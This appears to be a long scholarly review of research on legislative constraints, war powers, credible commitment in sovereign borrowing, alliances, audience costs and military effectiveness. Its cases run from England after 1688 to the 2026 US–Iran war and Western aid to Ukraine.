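This is the better test of whether safety comes before strong parliaments, since a clause on declaring war may not affect modern deployments. It suggests that countries with strong parliaments are more peaceful partly because they have fewer enemies.

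Morgan (2021), in *Balancing Domestic Oversight with Collective Responsibility*, examines eight eastern European countries that had a parliamentary veto before they joined NATO. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia gave it up around the time they joined, to make joint operations easier. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept it, although all three border Russia. Evidently, fear of attack does not always lead a country to give up parliamentary approval for the sake of faster decisions.

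### Europe's parliaments and the Iraq war

The 2003 invasion of Iraq let researchers compare democracies facing the same decision at the same time. In every one of the 25 countries that were in the European Union or about to join it, most citizens opposed taking part without a United Nations mandate. Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall (2010), in *Parliamentary War Powers*, rated each parliament's power to approve deployments, control their budgets, obtain information, force debates and dismiss ministers. They then compared these ratings with each country's contribution to the war.

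| Parliament's war powers | Countries | Sent forces to the war | Gave logistical support only | Took no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong or strong | 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak or very weak | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Dieterich and colleagues found a statistically significant link between strong parliaments and low involvement. Britain and Poland, the two countries that sent ground combat troops, had parliaments with weak powers, while all five countries that stayed out completely had parliaments with strong powers.

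But four of those five, Austria, Finland, Malta and Sweden, were outside NATO and had traditions of neutrality or non-alignment, so they would probably have stayed out whatever powers their parliaments had. The ratings also count legal neutrality as one of parliament's powers when parliament can change it, so part of the link comes from how the ratings define those powers.

Individual cases also fit the theory poorly. Denmark's parliament had strong powers, but a right to refuse affects policy only if legislators want to use it, and they approved sending naval forces against the wishes of most Danes. Tony Blair did not legally need the House of Commons to approve British participation, but he held a vote and won it. France's parliament had very weak powers, yet France opposed the invasion because its president did.

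In August 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria over its use of chemical weapons. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and accepted the result. President Barack Obama then turned to Congress, where he seemed likely to lose too. Before any vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the strike never took place. The British practice of seeking parliamentary approval before military action proved fragile in 2018, when Theresa May joined strikes on Syria without a vote.

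Morgan reviews the wider research and finds limited support for the idea that parliaments make countries more peaceful. In a 2018 study of five military missions, covering between 25 and 35 countries, Wolfgang Wagner called the evidence "modest" because loyalty to allies could outweigh a parliament's reluctance. Consent also affects how a country fights. Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald found that coalition governments restricted their troops in Afghanistan more than presidents or single-party governments did. A coalition may secure approval for a mission only by limiting what its soldiers can do.

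### Why presidents seek approval for large wars

Hulme (2025), in *War and Responsibility*, points out that no American president started a full-scale war without congressional authorisation in the seven decades after the Korean War began. Harry Truman had entered that war without authorisation, and about 30,000 Americans died in combat. Congress passed authorisations before the major fighting in Vietnam, the Gulf War, Afghanistan and Iraq. Many scholars take the hundreds of times presidents have used force without a vote since 1950 as proof that Congress no longer restrains them, but the large wars after Korea are evidence against that view.

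Hulme attributes the difference to what he calls loss responsibility costs, the political damage a president suffers when a war goes badly. A president who acted without Congress takes the blame alone, but members who voted for the war share it and find it harder to attack him. Lyndon Johnson wanted Congress "in on the takeoff" in Vietnam so that it would share responsibility if the war went badly.

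In Hulme's model, a president chooses an amount of force f against an enemy of strength t. His chance of winning is p = f/(f + t), and his payoff from fighting is

p - sf - (1 - p)kf/β

Victory is worth 1. The term sf is the cost of fighting, and the last term is the political damage from defeat multiplied by the chance of defeat. That damage rises with the amount of force used and falls with β, which measures how much Congress informally supports the goal. By assumption, formal authorisation removes the last term.

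The president's best choice when he acts alone is f = √(t(1 - kt/β)/s) - t. With authorisation, it is √(t/s) - t. Hulme's illustrative values of s = 0.15, k = 0.5 and β = 1 give these results:

| Enemy strength | Force used alone | Force used with authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.66 |

Authorisation makes almost no difference against a weak enemy, but a president acting without it will hardly fight a strong one. Informal support also matters, since halving β cuts the force a president acting alone uses against an enemy of strength 0.6 from 1.07 to 0.66.

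The model also explains why Congress rarely votes. Members who favour a small operation gain nothing by approving it, since the president will act anyway and they can criticise him if it fails, provided they have not voted for it. Representative Jack Kingston described the attitude to bombing the Islamic State in 2014 as "Just bomb the place and tell us about it later". Congress votes only when its approval makes a large difference to what the president will do. The president asks for approval only when he expects to win, so the high success rate of these requests does not show that Congress would approve any request.

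Hulme tested the model by measuring support for the use of force, as expressed in congressional speeches, during nearly 200 crises since the Second World War. Presidents who used significant force without a formal vote almost always had informal support in Congress beforehand. In 1989, for instance, members of both parties attacked George H. W. Bush for failing to help a coup in Panama, but the Senate set aside a proposal to authorise force there. By Hulme's count, Panama and Somalia had the most American combat deaths of any unauthorised operations since the Korean War, with fewer than 25 each. He also lists 24 occasions when a lack of support in Congress seems to have deterred a president from using force.

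Four authorised wars are too few to establish a rule, so these occasions are important evidence. But interpreting them depends on historians' judgments about what a president would otherwise have done, and presidents have reasons to blame Congress for their own caution. Presidents can also create the support that Hulme measures, as the Bush administration did before the Iraq war.

Even if Hulme is right that Congress restrains presidents, his model does not imply that its approval improves decisions. Authorisation reduces the president's personal risk, which makes him willing to use more force and accept worse odds. Congress voted on both Vietnam and Iraq, and approved the use of force each time.

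### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. President Donald Trump had not asked Congress to authorise it. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil.

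Congressional opponents of the war forced votes on it within a week. The Senate rejected a resolution to end American participation by 53 votes to 47 on 4 March, and the House rejected another by 219 to 212 the next day. Nearly all Republicans voted against the resolutions. Even if the resolutions had passed, they would probably not have stopped the war, since Trump could have vetoed them.

Shortly before the war, American newspapers reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned the White House about low munitions stocks and a lack of allied support. Trump rejected the reports and said that Caine believed a war would be easily won. In early polls, more Americans disapproved of the strikes than approved, although most Republicans supported them.

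Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in early April. By then, American and Israeli strikes had heavily damaged Iran's navy, missile forces and military leadership, and fewer than 20 American service members had died. But the Iranian government had survived, with Khamenei's son as the new supreme leader, and the ceasefire left Iran's enriched uranium and the future of the strait to negotiation. At that point, the United States had done much better than Iran in terms of battlefield damage, but it had not won if victory meant removing the government or settling the nuclear question.

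The administration argued that the president's authority as commander-in-chief allowed him to act against an imminent threat from Iran's missiles and nuclear programme. Its supporters added that presidents of both parties had used force without a vote, including in Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011, and that Congress had the chance to object and declined. They also argued that a public debate about the date and purpose of an attack would have given Iran's leaders time to hide, and that the first day's strikes depended on catching them together.

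The need for surprise is a strong reason to keep the timing of the first strike secret, but a weaker reason to avoid a debate in Congress on whether to go to war. The United States had spent weeks moving forces to the region and negotiating with Iran, so Iran already knew that an attack was possible. Congress could have debated a conditional authorisation then, as it did before both wars with Iraq, and left the date to the president. However, a defeat in Congress could have weakened the American position in the talks.

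Hulme defines a full-scale war as one in which hundreds of American combat deaths are reasonably foreseeable at the start, and whether this war contradicts his pattern depends on that definition. Trump relied on air and naval power, and if he expected few American losses, the war belongs with Kosovo and Libya, though on a much larger scale. If the risk to American bases within range of Iranian missiles made hundreds of deaths foreseeable, the war is the first clear exception since Korea. The low death toll at the ceasefire favours the first reading but does not prove it, because the definition depends on what leaders could expect beforehand.

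The war exposes a weakness in measuring the size of a conflict by American deaths. A president can now do enormous damage to another state, and disrupt the world's oil supply, while risking few of his own soldiers. If casualties lead presidents to seek Congress's approval, long-range weapons allow them to start much larger wars without it. The failed resolutions fit another part of Hulme's account, since most members neither authorised the war nor stopped it. They are weaker evidence that Congress had wanted the war, because members of a president's party may refuse to undercut him during a war they would not have chosen.

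A study that sorts wars by Polity score would classify the Iran war under the United States' rating, whether or not Congress approved it. A defender of constraint could answer that Trump bypassed Congress, so any failure is evidence against acting without legislative consent. That answer is fair only if every war is classified the same way. Sorting wars by whether the legislature approved them beforehand puts Iran, Korea and Kosovo among the unapproved wars, and Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the approved ones.

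A vote also might not have prevented the war, since the majorities that refused to end it might have authorised it if Trump had asked. But he would have had to state his aims, and members could have questioned Caine about munitions and the strait before the first strike, when the answers could have changed the plan.

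## Whether lenders, allies and enemies believe constrained governments

The veto points that make a government slow to act also make it slow to break its promises. If a leader needs a legislature's agreement to stop paying a debt or leave an alliance, lenders and allies have less reason to worry that he will change his mind. Economists and political scientists call this a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because they can see that breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it.

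A legislature can make a government's debts safer but its threats less credible, because a veto player protects a promise only if breaking it requires their consent. When the law sets aside a tax to pay bondholders, they get their money until the legislature changes the law. Foreign aid that needs a new vote each year ends as soon as one veto player refuses. A threat of war is also harder to believe if the leader must get approval before carrying it out.

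### English borrowing before and after 1688

Seventeenth-century English kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The crown then stopped paying interest, cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the money only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

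*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) explains why concern for their reputations was not enough to make kings repay their loans. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay. But a king who may lose his throne in a major war cares more about money now than good credit later, so lending to him is riskiest when he most needs to borrow.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent the crown money. For each long-term loan, Parliament also began setting aside a new tax to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to a large loan formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had missed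 its interest payments while still drawing on the loan, the Bank would have had to stop paying out the rest. Poast (2015) argues in *Central Banks at War* that central banks like this one play the key role in helping governments borrow in wartime.

North and Weingast's figures show how quickly borrowing grew:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short loans only |
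| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

England's government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697, as the government borrowed to fight a war against France. The war explains why the government wanted to borrow more, but not why lenders agreed.

### How cheap credit pays for long rivalries

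A government that can spend 3 million a year on interest can service a debt of 100 million at 3 percent, but only 50 million at 6 percent. At the lower rate, it can borrow twice as much for a war with the same taxes.

A small doubt is enough to cause this difference. Suppose a lender can earn 3 percent on a safe investment. If he thinks the government has a 3 percent chance each year of defaulting and paying him nothing, he needs an interest rate of a little over 6 percent to do equally well on average.

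*The Democratic Advantage* (Schultz and Weingast 2003) argues that cheap credit gives liberal states an advantage in long rivalries. A state that can borrow in wartime can spread the cost over many years instead of raising taxes steeply all at once. This does less damage to the economy, whose tax revenue will fund the next war. The paper applies the argument to Britain's rivalry with France from 1688 to 1815 and to the Cold War.

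The British and French debts just before the French Revolution fit the argument well. The economic historian David Weir estimated that Britain's debt in 1788 was about 1.8 times its national income, while France's was a little over half. Payments on the debt still took a similar share of tax revenue in both countries, because Britain taxed more heavily and paid only about 3.8 percent a year on its debt, against about 7.5 percent for France. Part of what France paid was principal, because it had sold many annuities that expired when the holder died, so the gap in true interest rates was smaller.

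The Cold War is a less useful comparison. The American government's debt to the public rose from about 25 percent of national output in 1981 to about 39 percent in 1989, partly to pay for a military build-up. The Soviet government had pressed workers for decades to buy state bonds, and in 1957 Khrushchev postponed repayment for some 20 years. By the late 1980s the government was covering much of its deficit by printing money, which made shortages worse. But the United States was far richer and could borrow from private savers and banks, which a planned economy largely lacks. Those differences would have mattered even if the Soviet leader had faced a strong legislature. American rates were also not always low. Ten-year bonds paid nearly 14 percent in 1981, mostly because lenders feared inflation.

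### Whether Parliament was the reason

Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and Commitment* found that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high for decades after 1688 and at times rose. British rates did not match the lowest on the continent until about 1730. The historian Stephan Epstein pointed out that in the early 1690s England was paying 10 percent on short-term loans, while the Dutch Republic paid under 4 percent on long-term loans and France about 5. France was an absolute monarchy, so limits on the ruler cannot have been the only way to get cheap credit. Epstein thought England was adopting financial methods that other countries already used.

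Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that politics had prevented England from adopting them. Lenders will buy long-term debt only if they expect the government to raise new taxes when money runs short. The French king could raise taxes largely on his own authority, but the English king needed Parliament, which did not trust him with the money. After 1688 Parliament granted taxes for short periods, starting with six months for customs duties, so it could punish misuse by not renewing them. By Cox's calculation, the revenue it could cut off was about 7 percent of James II's annual income and 69 percent of William and Mary's. Parliament then became willing to grant much more.

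Cox also argues that access to credit shows more of the change than interest rates do. A high rate gives an unreliable king another reason to default, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending him less, for shorter periods or not at all. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Nobody had previously offered the crown such loans voluntarily at any rate it would pay. The first loans carried 13.5 percent interest, and Cox counts the fall to 8.5 percent by 1699 as further evidence that lenders were coming to trust the new arrangement.

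This is a good answer to the evidence on rates, but it changes North and Weingast's theory. In their account, lenders felt safe because Parliament could veto a default. Cox thinks such a veto was impossible. If the tax set aside for a loan brought in too little, either the Crown or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to agree to a new tax. Parliament instead gained a veto over new borrowing, and lenders trusted the debt because Parliament had approved it and was likely to find the money.

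The credibility of Parliament's promises therefore depended on whether its members wanted to keep them. Stasavage (2003), in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State*, concludes that Britain's better access to credit owed as much to the Whig Party, which was close to the government's creditors, as to the new constitution. He thinks lenders in France would have lacked the political allies to make English-style institutions work. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015), which draws on seven centuries of European history, also argues that it matters who controls the institutions as well as whether they exist.

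Some modern evidence suggests that democracies have no advantage in borrowing. A study of 80 developing countries from 1971 to 1997 found that democracies paid about the same interest rates as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts. In a blog post reviewing this debate, Kalyanpur notes that Schultz and Weingast assumed that creditors were part of domestic politics. Foreign banks cannot vote against a government that defaults, and the citizens who can vote may prefer default to higher taxes.

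Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, found a flaw in studies that compare only countries with credit ratings. From 1987 to 2003, counting each country once per year, the two main rating agencies had rated 67 percent of democracies but only 17 percent of autocracies. Most of the rated autocracies were oil monarchies, strategically important dictatorships or stable governments with large markets, such as China and Singapore. These studies therefore compare fairly ordinary democracies with unusually creditworthy autocracies. After correcting for this, Beaulieu and colleagues found that democracies had better access to the bond market and also got better ratings. The result for ratings is less secure than the result for access because it depends partly on treating some of a democracy's wealth as a product of its institutions. It would shrink if that wealth came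 from somewhere else.

Veto players can also put lenders at risk. In 2011 the American government needed Congress to raise the legal limit on its debt to keep paying its bills, so Congress could cause a default by failing to agree. The president and the House of Representatives argued for months, and Standard & Poor's lowered the country's credit rating.

### When borrowing makes peace harder

Easy credit can also help cause or prolong wars. In *Borrowed Power*, Slantchev (2012) observes that governments are more likely to default after losing a war. A government that has borrowed heavily must repay its debt if it makes peace but may escape it if it fights and loses, so it will demand more in a settlement than it would without debt.

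Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 20 of that value. State A has borrowed money and will repay it unless it loses. State B has no debt and can expect 40 from fighting, so it will concede at most 60.

| A's debt | What A expects from fighting | Least A will accept in peace | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
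| 0 | 40 | 40 | Yes, between 40 and 60 |
| 30 | 25 | 55 | Yes, between 55 and 60 |
| 50 | 15 | 65 | No |

With a debt of 50, A has a 50% chance of keeping 80 - 50 = 30, so fighting is worth 15 to it. To do as well in peace, A needs 65, which is that 15 plus the 50 it owes. In general, even if neither side is mistaken about the other, no deal exists when the two sides' debts, each multiplied by that side's chance of losing, add up to more than the war would destroy.

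Germany in the First World War came close to this position. It covered most of its war deficit by borrowing, and its finance minister, Karl Helfferich, planned to recover the money through a huge payment from the Allies after a German victory. As the debt grew, Germany became less able to afford a peace without such a payment.

The effect depends on the chance that losing would let A escape its debt. If A still had to repay after losing, the debt would reduce its payoff equally in war and peace, and it would accept 40 however much it owed. A constrained government with a strong commitment to repay should therefore have less reason to gamble on war. But a defeat that brings down the government may also end that commitment. The price of Bank of England bonds fell when Louis XIV's armies advanced in support of the Stuart claimant to the English throne, because investors expected a restored Stuart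 king to repudiate debt that had funded the effort to keep his family out of power.

Good credit also weakens one of the checks on starting a war. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Sarah Kreps reports that Americans support wars more when the government borrows for them than when it raises taxes. Matt DiGiuseppe reports that countries with good credit spend more on their armed forces, especially when they face a threat. The need for voters' consent is supposed to make leaders careful about war, but that consent is easier to get if voters don't feel the cost until years later.

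### More allies, or better ones

Democracies may also win because other states are willing to fight beside them. In the 2003 exchange over Desch's recount, Ajin Choi argued that democracies make more effective wartime allies because veto players make it hard for a leader to abandon a joint war effort, and open politics lets allies anticipate problems. Desch had claimed that democratic allies were no more likely to be on the winning side.

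In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015) argue that the number of allies matters more than their quality. They studied wars and lesser military disputes from 1816 to 2000 and found that democracies fight in larger coalitions and that larger coalitions win more often. In one of their models, if a state that scores 0 on the Polity scale has a 50 percent chance of having at least one partner in a war, the same state would have a 32 percent chance at -10, the most autocratic score, and a 68 percent chance at +10, the most democratic.

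In Good Authority, they argue that this is because democratic leaders tend to seek things that many countries can enjoy at once, such as open sea lanes or secure borders, while autocrats more often seek territory or oil. An extra ally takes little away from the others when the goal can be shared, but it wants a portion of any territory or oil. The theory does not depend on democracies being more trustworthy. Their example is the Korean War, in which 16 of the 22 members of the American-led coalition were democracies. Most were far from Korea and many sent few troops. The war ended in a draw, so a large coalition does not guarantee victory.

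Graham and colleagues conclude that coalition size accounts for most of the democratic advantage, and in some models all of it. The table shows how much of the advantage remains when a state at +10 and a state at -10 have coalitions of the same size and are otherwise identical. The figures are calculated from the coefficients in the paper's *Appendix*, assuming that a state at 0 has an even chance of winning.

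| How the model treats partners | Democracy's remaining advantage in wars | In all disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of partners, taken as given | 17 points | 10 points |
| Having any partner, estimated jointly with victory | 0 points | -1 point |
| Number of partners in three bands, estimated jointly with victory | 6 points | 7 points |
| Partners' military strength, estimated jointly with victory | 15 points | 10 points |

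The joint models allow for unmeasured causes that affect both who gets partners and who wins. For example, a state may attract partners because it looks likely to win.

None of the remaining effects in wars is statistically significant, but each estimate comes from only about 340 cases, so an advantage of 15 or 17 points could be real. In the much larger sample of disputes, the effect of democracy remains significant in three of the four models. In one model of wars in the appendix, which uses a yes-or-no measure of democracy, democracy has a significant effect and the partners' strength does not. Coalition size does seem to be a large part of the explanation, but the claim in Good Authority that it leaves nothing else to explain is too strong.

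If democracies attract more partners because of how they are governed, then larger coalitions are one way democracy produces victories, rather than a competing explanation for them. Lake raised this objection to Desch's recount.

The evidence that allies prefer democracies because they are reliable is weaker. If all states had this preference, autocracies would be more likely to ally with democracies than with each other. Instead, Graham and colleagues estimate that in any given year two democracies have a 9.4 percent chance of being allied, two autocracies 7.7 percent, and a democracy and an autocracy only 3.0 percent. States seem to prefer governments like their own, although Cold War blocs and shared enemies could produce the same pattern. In *Executive Decision-making Constraint and Alliance Institutionalization*, Parowczenko (2016) tested whether leaders with few constraints offer more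 military cooperation in advance when they ally with highly constrained ones, perhaps because their promises are less reliable, and found only tenuous support. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation*, a November 2026 review by Pevehouse and Tallberg, describes a shift in research on international organisations from why democracies cooperate well to how autocracies cooperate with each other.

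### Changes of government and support for Ukraine

Elections could make democracies less reliable, because voters can replace a leader who made a promise with one who opposes it. In 2004 Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that this makes democracies worse allies when war comes. But in 2009 Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied how alliances end and found that a new leader with different supporters made an autocracy more likely to break an alliance but had little effect on a democracy. One likely reason is that a new democratic leader inherits the legislature, courts and civil service that helped make the promise.

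Western support for Ukraine since Russia's 2022 invasion shows both patterns. In June 2024 President Biden signed a ten-year security agreement with Ukraine. The Senate had not approved it as a treaty, so the next president could abandon its aims without the Senate's consent. In March 2025, after Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. It restored both when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. Later that year Trump switched from giving Ukraine weapons to selling them to European governments that would pass them on.

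Most European commitments to Ukraine survived changes of government. Britain kept sending weapons after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, as did Germany after Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz in May 2025. In Slovakia, however, Robert Fico won the 2023 election after promising to stop military aid, and his government ended deliveries from the army's stocks, though Slovak companies kept selling arms to Ukraine.

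The policy changed little after elections in Britain and Germany because the main parties largely agreed on it. In the United States and Slovakia the main parties disagreed, and no veto player could force a new leader to continue the policy. American aid depended on a president willing to send it and on new money from Congress, which had already delayed it for six months in 2023–24.

Governments can reduce this risk by paying in advance. In December 2025 the leaders of the European Union agreed to borrow €90 billion to lend to Ukraine over the next two years. A new government in one member state cannot easily take back money Ukraine has already received, although it can still obstruct the remaining payments.

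None of this shows that autocracies are more dependable. Kim Jong Un did not need a legislature's approval to send thousands of North Korean soldiers to fight for Russia in late 2024, and he would not need it to withdraw them. Ukraine is also a hard case for judging alliances, because neither the United States nor any European state had promised by treaty to defend it. A president might find it harder to abandon a NATO member that the Senate had voted to protect.

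### Threats and the cost of backing down

In 1994 James Fearon argued that leaders can make a threat more credible by making it in public, because people at home may punish them for embarrassing the country if they back down. This punishment is called an audience cost. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders usually face higher audience costs, so their threats should be more credible.

Suppose a leader who does not intend to fight would gain 10 if his bluff worked. If he would lose 1 by backing down, bluffing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 9 percent. If he would lose 40, he needs a chance above 80 percent. A leader with more to lose by backing down will bluff less often, so his enemy has more reason to believe him. He may also become trapped by his threat. If a war would leave him 20 worse off, he would have avoided it before making the threat, but afterwards he will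 prefer it to backing down and losing 40.

Kenneth Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) gives the opposition a larger role. Opposition parties know something about the government's real willingness to fight, and they want to win the next election. They gain little by opposing a popular war the government is likely to win, but much by exposing a bluff, so an enemy can learn from what they say.

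Suppose an enemy thinks half of a government's threats are bluffs, and that the opposition party supports 90 percent of genuine threats and 30 percent of bluffs, and speaks against the rest. If the opposition supports a threat, the chance that it is genuine rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the opposition speaks against it, the chance falls to about 13 percent. Open politics therefore makes some threats more credible and others less credible, and a government that expects the opposition to expose a bluff has a reason not to bluff.

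Schultz's best-known case is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain demanded that a small French force leave a fort on the upper Nile. Leading members of the Liberal opposition publicly supported the Conservative government, and France gave way. The Liberals' support showed the French that Britain was unlikely to back down. But Britain also had a much stronger navy and a larger army nearby, which would have given France good reason to withdraw anyway.

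Schultz also found that states were less likely to respond with force when a democracy started a dispute with them. Downes and Todd Sechser showed in 2012 that this is poor evidence about threats. Many of the disputes in the data involved no threat, such as those in which one country's patrol boats seized another's fishing vessels. A state can also decline to respond with force without giving in. Downes and Sechser searched the datasets that researchers had been using and found very few cases in which a democracy made a threat and got what it demanded.

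They then used a new list of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, each demanding that another state change what it was doing. Threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states. This is the most direct test of the theory, and the result is a serious problem for it. However, the list does not cover threats meant to deter an attack, and it may miss demands that a credible state never had to back with an explicit threat because the other side conceded early.

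Constraints on the leader may help explain the poor record. In 2012 Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line", and a year later he asked Congress to approve a strike. Audience costs gave him a reason to act, but Congress could have stopped him. Syria still agreed to surrender its declared chemical weapons while a strike was possible, so a threat does not have to be certain to have some effect.

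Weeks argued in 2008 that the group that can remove an autocrat for losing a war can also punish him for backing down from a threat. Most autocracies other than personalist regimes, she argued, can therefore make credible threats about as well as democracies can. The threats are credible only if the enemy can see that this group exists and might act, which is harder when politics takes place in private.

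Jessica Chen Weiss showed how China's leaders can use nationalist protests to signal their intentions to foreign governments. These protests are dangerous for the Communist Party because they can turn against it, and they become harder to stop as they grow. The government can therefore allow protests against a foreign country to show that a concession would risk unrest at home, or prevent them to show that it wants to settle. China allowed large protests after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after Chinese and American military planes collided in 2001, when it was looking for a way out of the crisis.

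This signal works only if foreign governments believe the protests could get out of control. If they think the police can clear the streets at any time, the government risks little by allowing a protest and reveals little about its resolve. An elected leader has less control over whether his critics speak, so their support is more convincing and their opposition more damaging.

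## Taxes, soldiers and endurance in long wars

Loans and allies can help a state fight a war, but its own taxpayers and soldiers bear much of the burden. Supporters of the democratic advantage think accountable governments get more from both. The evidence that these governments raise more money is stronger than the evidence that their soldiers fight more skillfully, and the advantage seems to shrink as wars get longer.

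### What rulers take in peacetime

Lake treats the state as a business with a local monopoly on protection. It can therefore charge more than protection costs to provide, and economists call the excess a rent. A ruler might collect rents through high taxes, bribes or trade monopolies for his friends. How much he can take depends on how easily his subjects can find out what he is doing and remove him. Removing him is easier in a democracy, where they can vote against him, than in an autocracy, where they may have to risk their lives.

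Rents shrink the economy because people invest less when they expect the ruler to take the proceeds. In Lake's theory, rents also make autocracies more expansionist, since conquest can bring in more of them.

Suppose two states each have an output of 100 and spend 10 percent of it on defence. In the first, the ruler takes another 20 percent as rents for himself and his supporters, and the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year. The second has no such rents and grows by 2.5 percent a year. After 50 years their outputs are 211 and 344. If both then raise taxes to 45 percent of output to fight a war, the state without rents can spend about 155 on it. The other can spend 95 if the ruler gives up his rents, but only 53 if he has to keep paying his supporters.

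Part of this difference comes from the invented gap in growth rates. If both grew at the same rate, the state without rents would still have 1.8 times as much to spend as a ruler who kept paying his supporters. But Reiter and Stam deny that greater resources explain democratic victories.

Goldsmith's *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* (2007) reports that in peacetime, democracies had lower defence spending burdens than other states and kept proportionately fewer soldiers. During wars, they made a greater defence effort than non-democracies. This fits the selectorate model's prediction that leaders with large coalitions try harder once a war has started.

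The Second World War supports Lake's emphasis on total resources more than the idea that democracies try harder. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimated that in 1943 military spending took 42 percent of national income in the United States, 55 percent in Britain, 61 percent in the Soviet Union and 70 percent in Germany. The dictatorships spent a larger share of their income on the war, but the American economy was so big that it could outproduce any of them. The United States also had time to convert its factories, because no enemy could invade it.

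### Casualties and conscription

An accountable leader also has to worry about how many of his own people a war kills. *Bear Any Burden* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2010) studied deaths in interstate wars from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer soldiers and civilians. It argues that democracies keep their losses down by building up more military strength during a war, finding powerful partners, choosing strategies that put fewer of their soldiers at risk, and fighting away from their own borders.

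Geography explains some of this, since the United States could hardly have fought its twentieth-century wars anywhere but overseas. A democracy may also save its own soldiers by killing more people on the other side. In other work, Downes found that democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to target enemy civilians in long wars of attrition.

Governments can also replace soldiers with expensive weapons. If richer taxpayers pay for most of the weapons and few families have a relative in the army, the average voter gives up little in a war and has less reason to oppose a bad one.

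How a state recruits soldiers may affect how carefully it uses them. *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011) compares conscription to seizing property without paying its full price. A government that drafts soldiers can replace them cheaply, while one that pays the market rate must pay it again to replace those it loses, and so has a reason to train and protect them.

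Horowitz and colleagues found that in wars from 1815 to 2001, volunteer armies suffered significantly fewer casualties than conscript armies. Democracies with volunteer armies suffered even fewer than the separate effects of regime and recruitment would predict. However, only 52 of the 286 armies with recruitment data were volunteer forces. Large wars can also lead states to adopt conscription, as the First World War did in Britain, so the size of the war, rather than the draft, may explain some of the difference in casualties. Horowitz and colleagues reply that states have also used conscripts in small wars, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

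Joseph Vasquez found the opposite pattern in a 2005 study of democracies in military disputes, most of which never became wars. Democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than those with volunteer armies. He argues that a draft reaches families with political influence, who make trouble for leaders when soldiers die. In both theories, governments are more careful with soldiers' lives when they have more to lose from their deaths, but the theories differ on whether that pressure comes from the army's budget or from soldiers' families.

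Horowitz and colleagues found that democracies accept very high casualties when an autocracy attacks them and their survival is at stake, sometimes even when defeat is certain.

### Whether democratic soldiers fight better

*Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness* (Reiter and Stam, 1998) compared armies in major battles from 1800 to 1982. Democratic armies had better leadership, substantially more initiative and slightly better logistics. Reiter and Stam think people who grow up in a culture that values individual initiative are more ready to act on their own in battle. They do not think soldiers are more willing to die for a democracy.

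The battle data came from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a private group that compiled them for the US Army. Its staff rated qualities such as morale and initiative by judgment, and knowing which army won could have led them to rate it higher. The numbers were also unreliable. In 1984, Army reviewers checked 159 entries for eight battles and judged 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army later corrected the errors it knew about.

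Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), used a corrected version of the data for the twentieth century and replaced the subjective ratings with the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. They had complete information on 223 battles and estimated three models, all controlling for numbers of troops and weapons.

| | Democracy only | With education, coups and culture | With education and coups, without culture |
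|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker more democratic | -0.224* | 0.362* | -0.107 |
| Attacker better educated | | -1.126* | -0.142 |
| Attacker had more recent coups | | 0.399* | 0.531* |
| Share of variation explained | 4% | 42% | 8% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The model predicts the logarithm of the ratio of attacker to defender losses, so a negative number means the attacker loses fewer soldiers for each defender lost. Democracy improves an army's loss ratio when considered on its own, but worsens it when all the controls are included.

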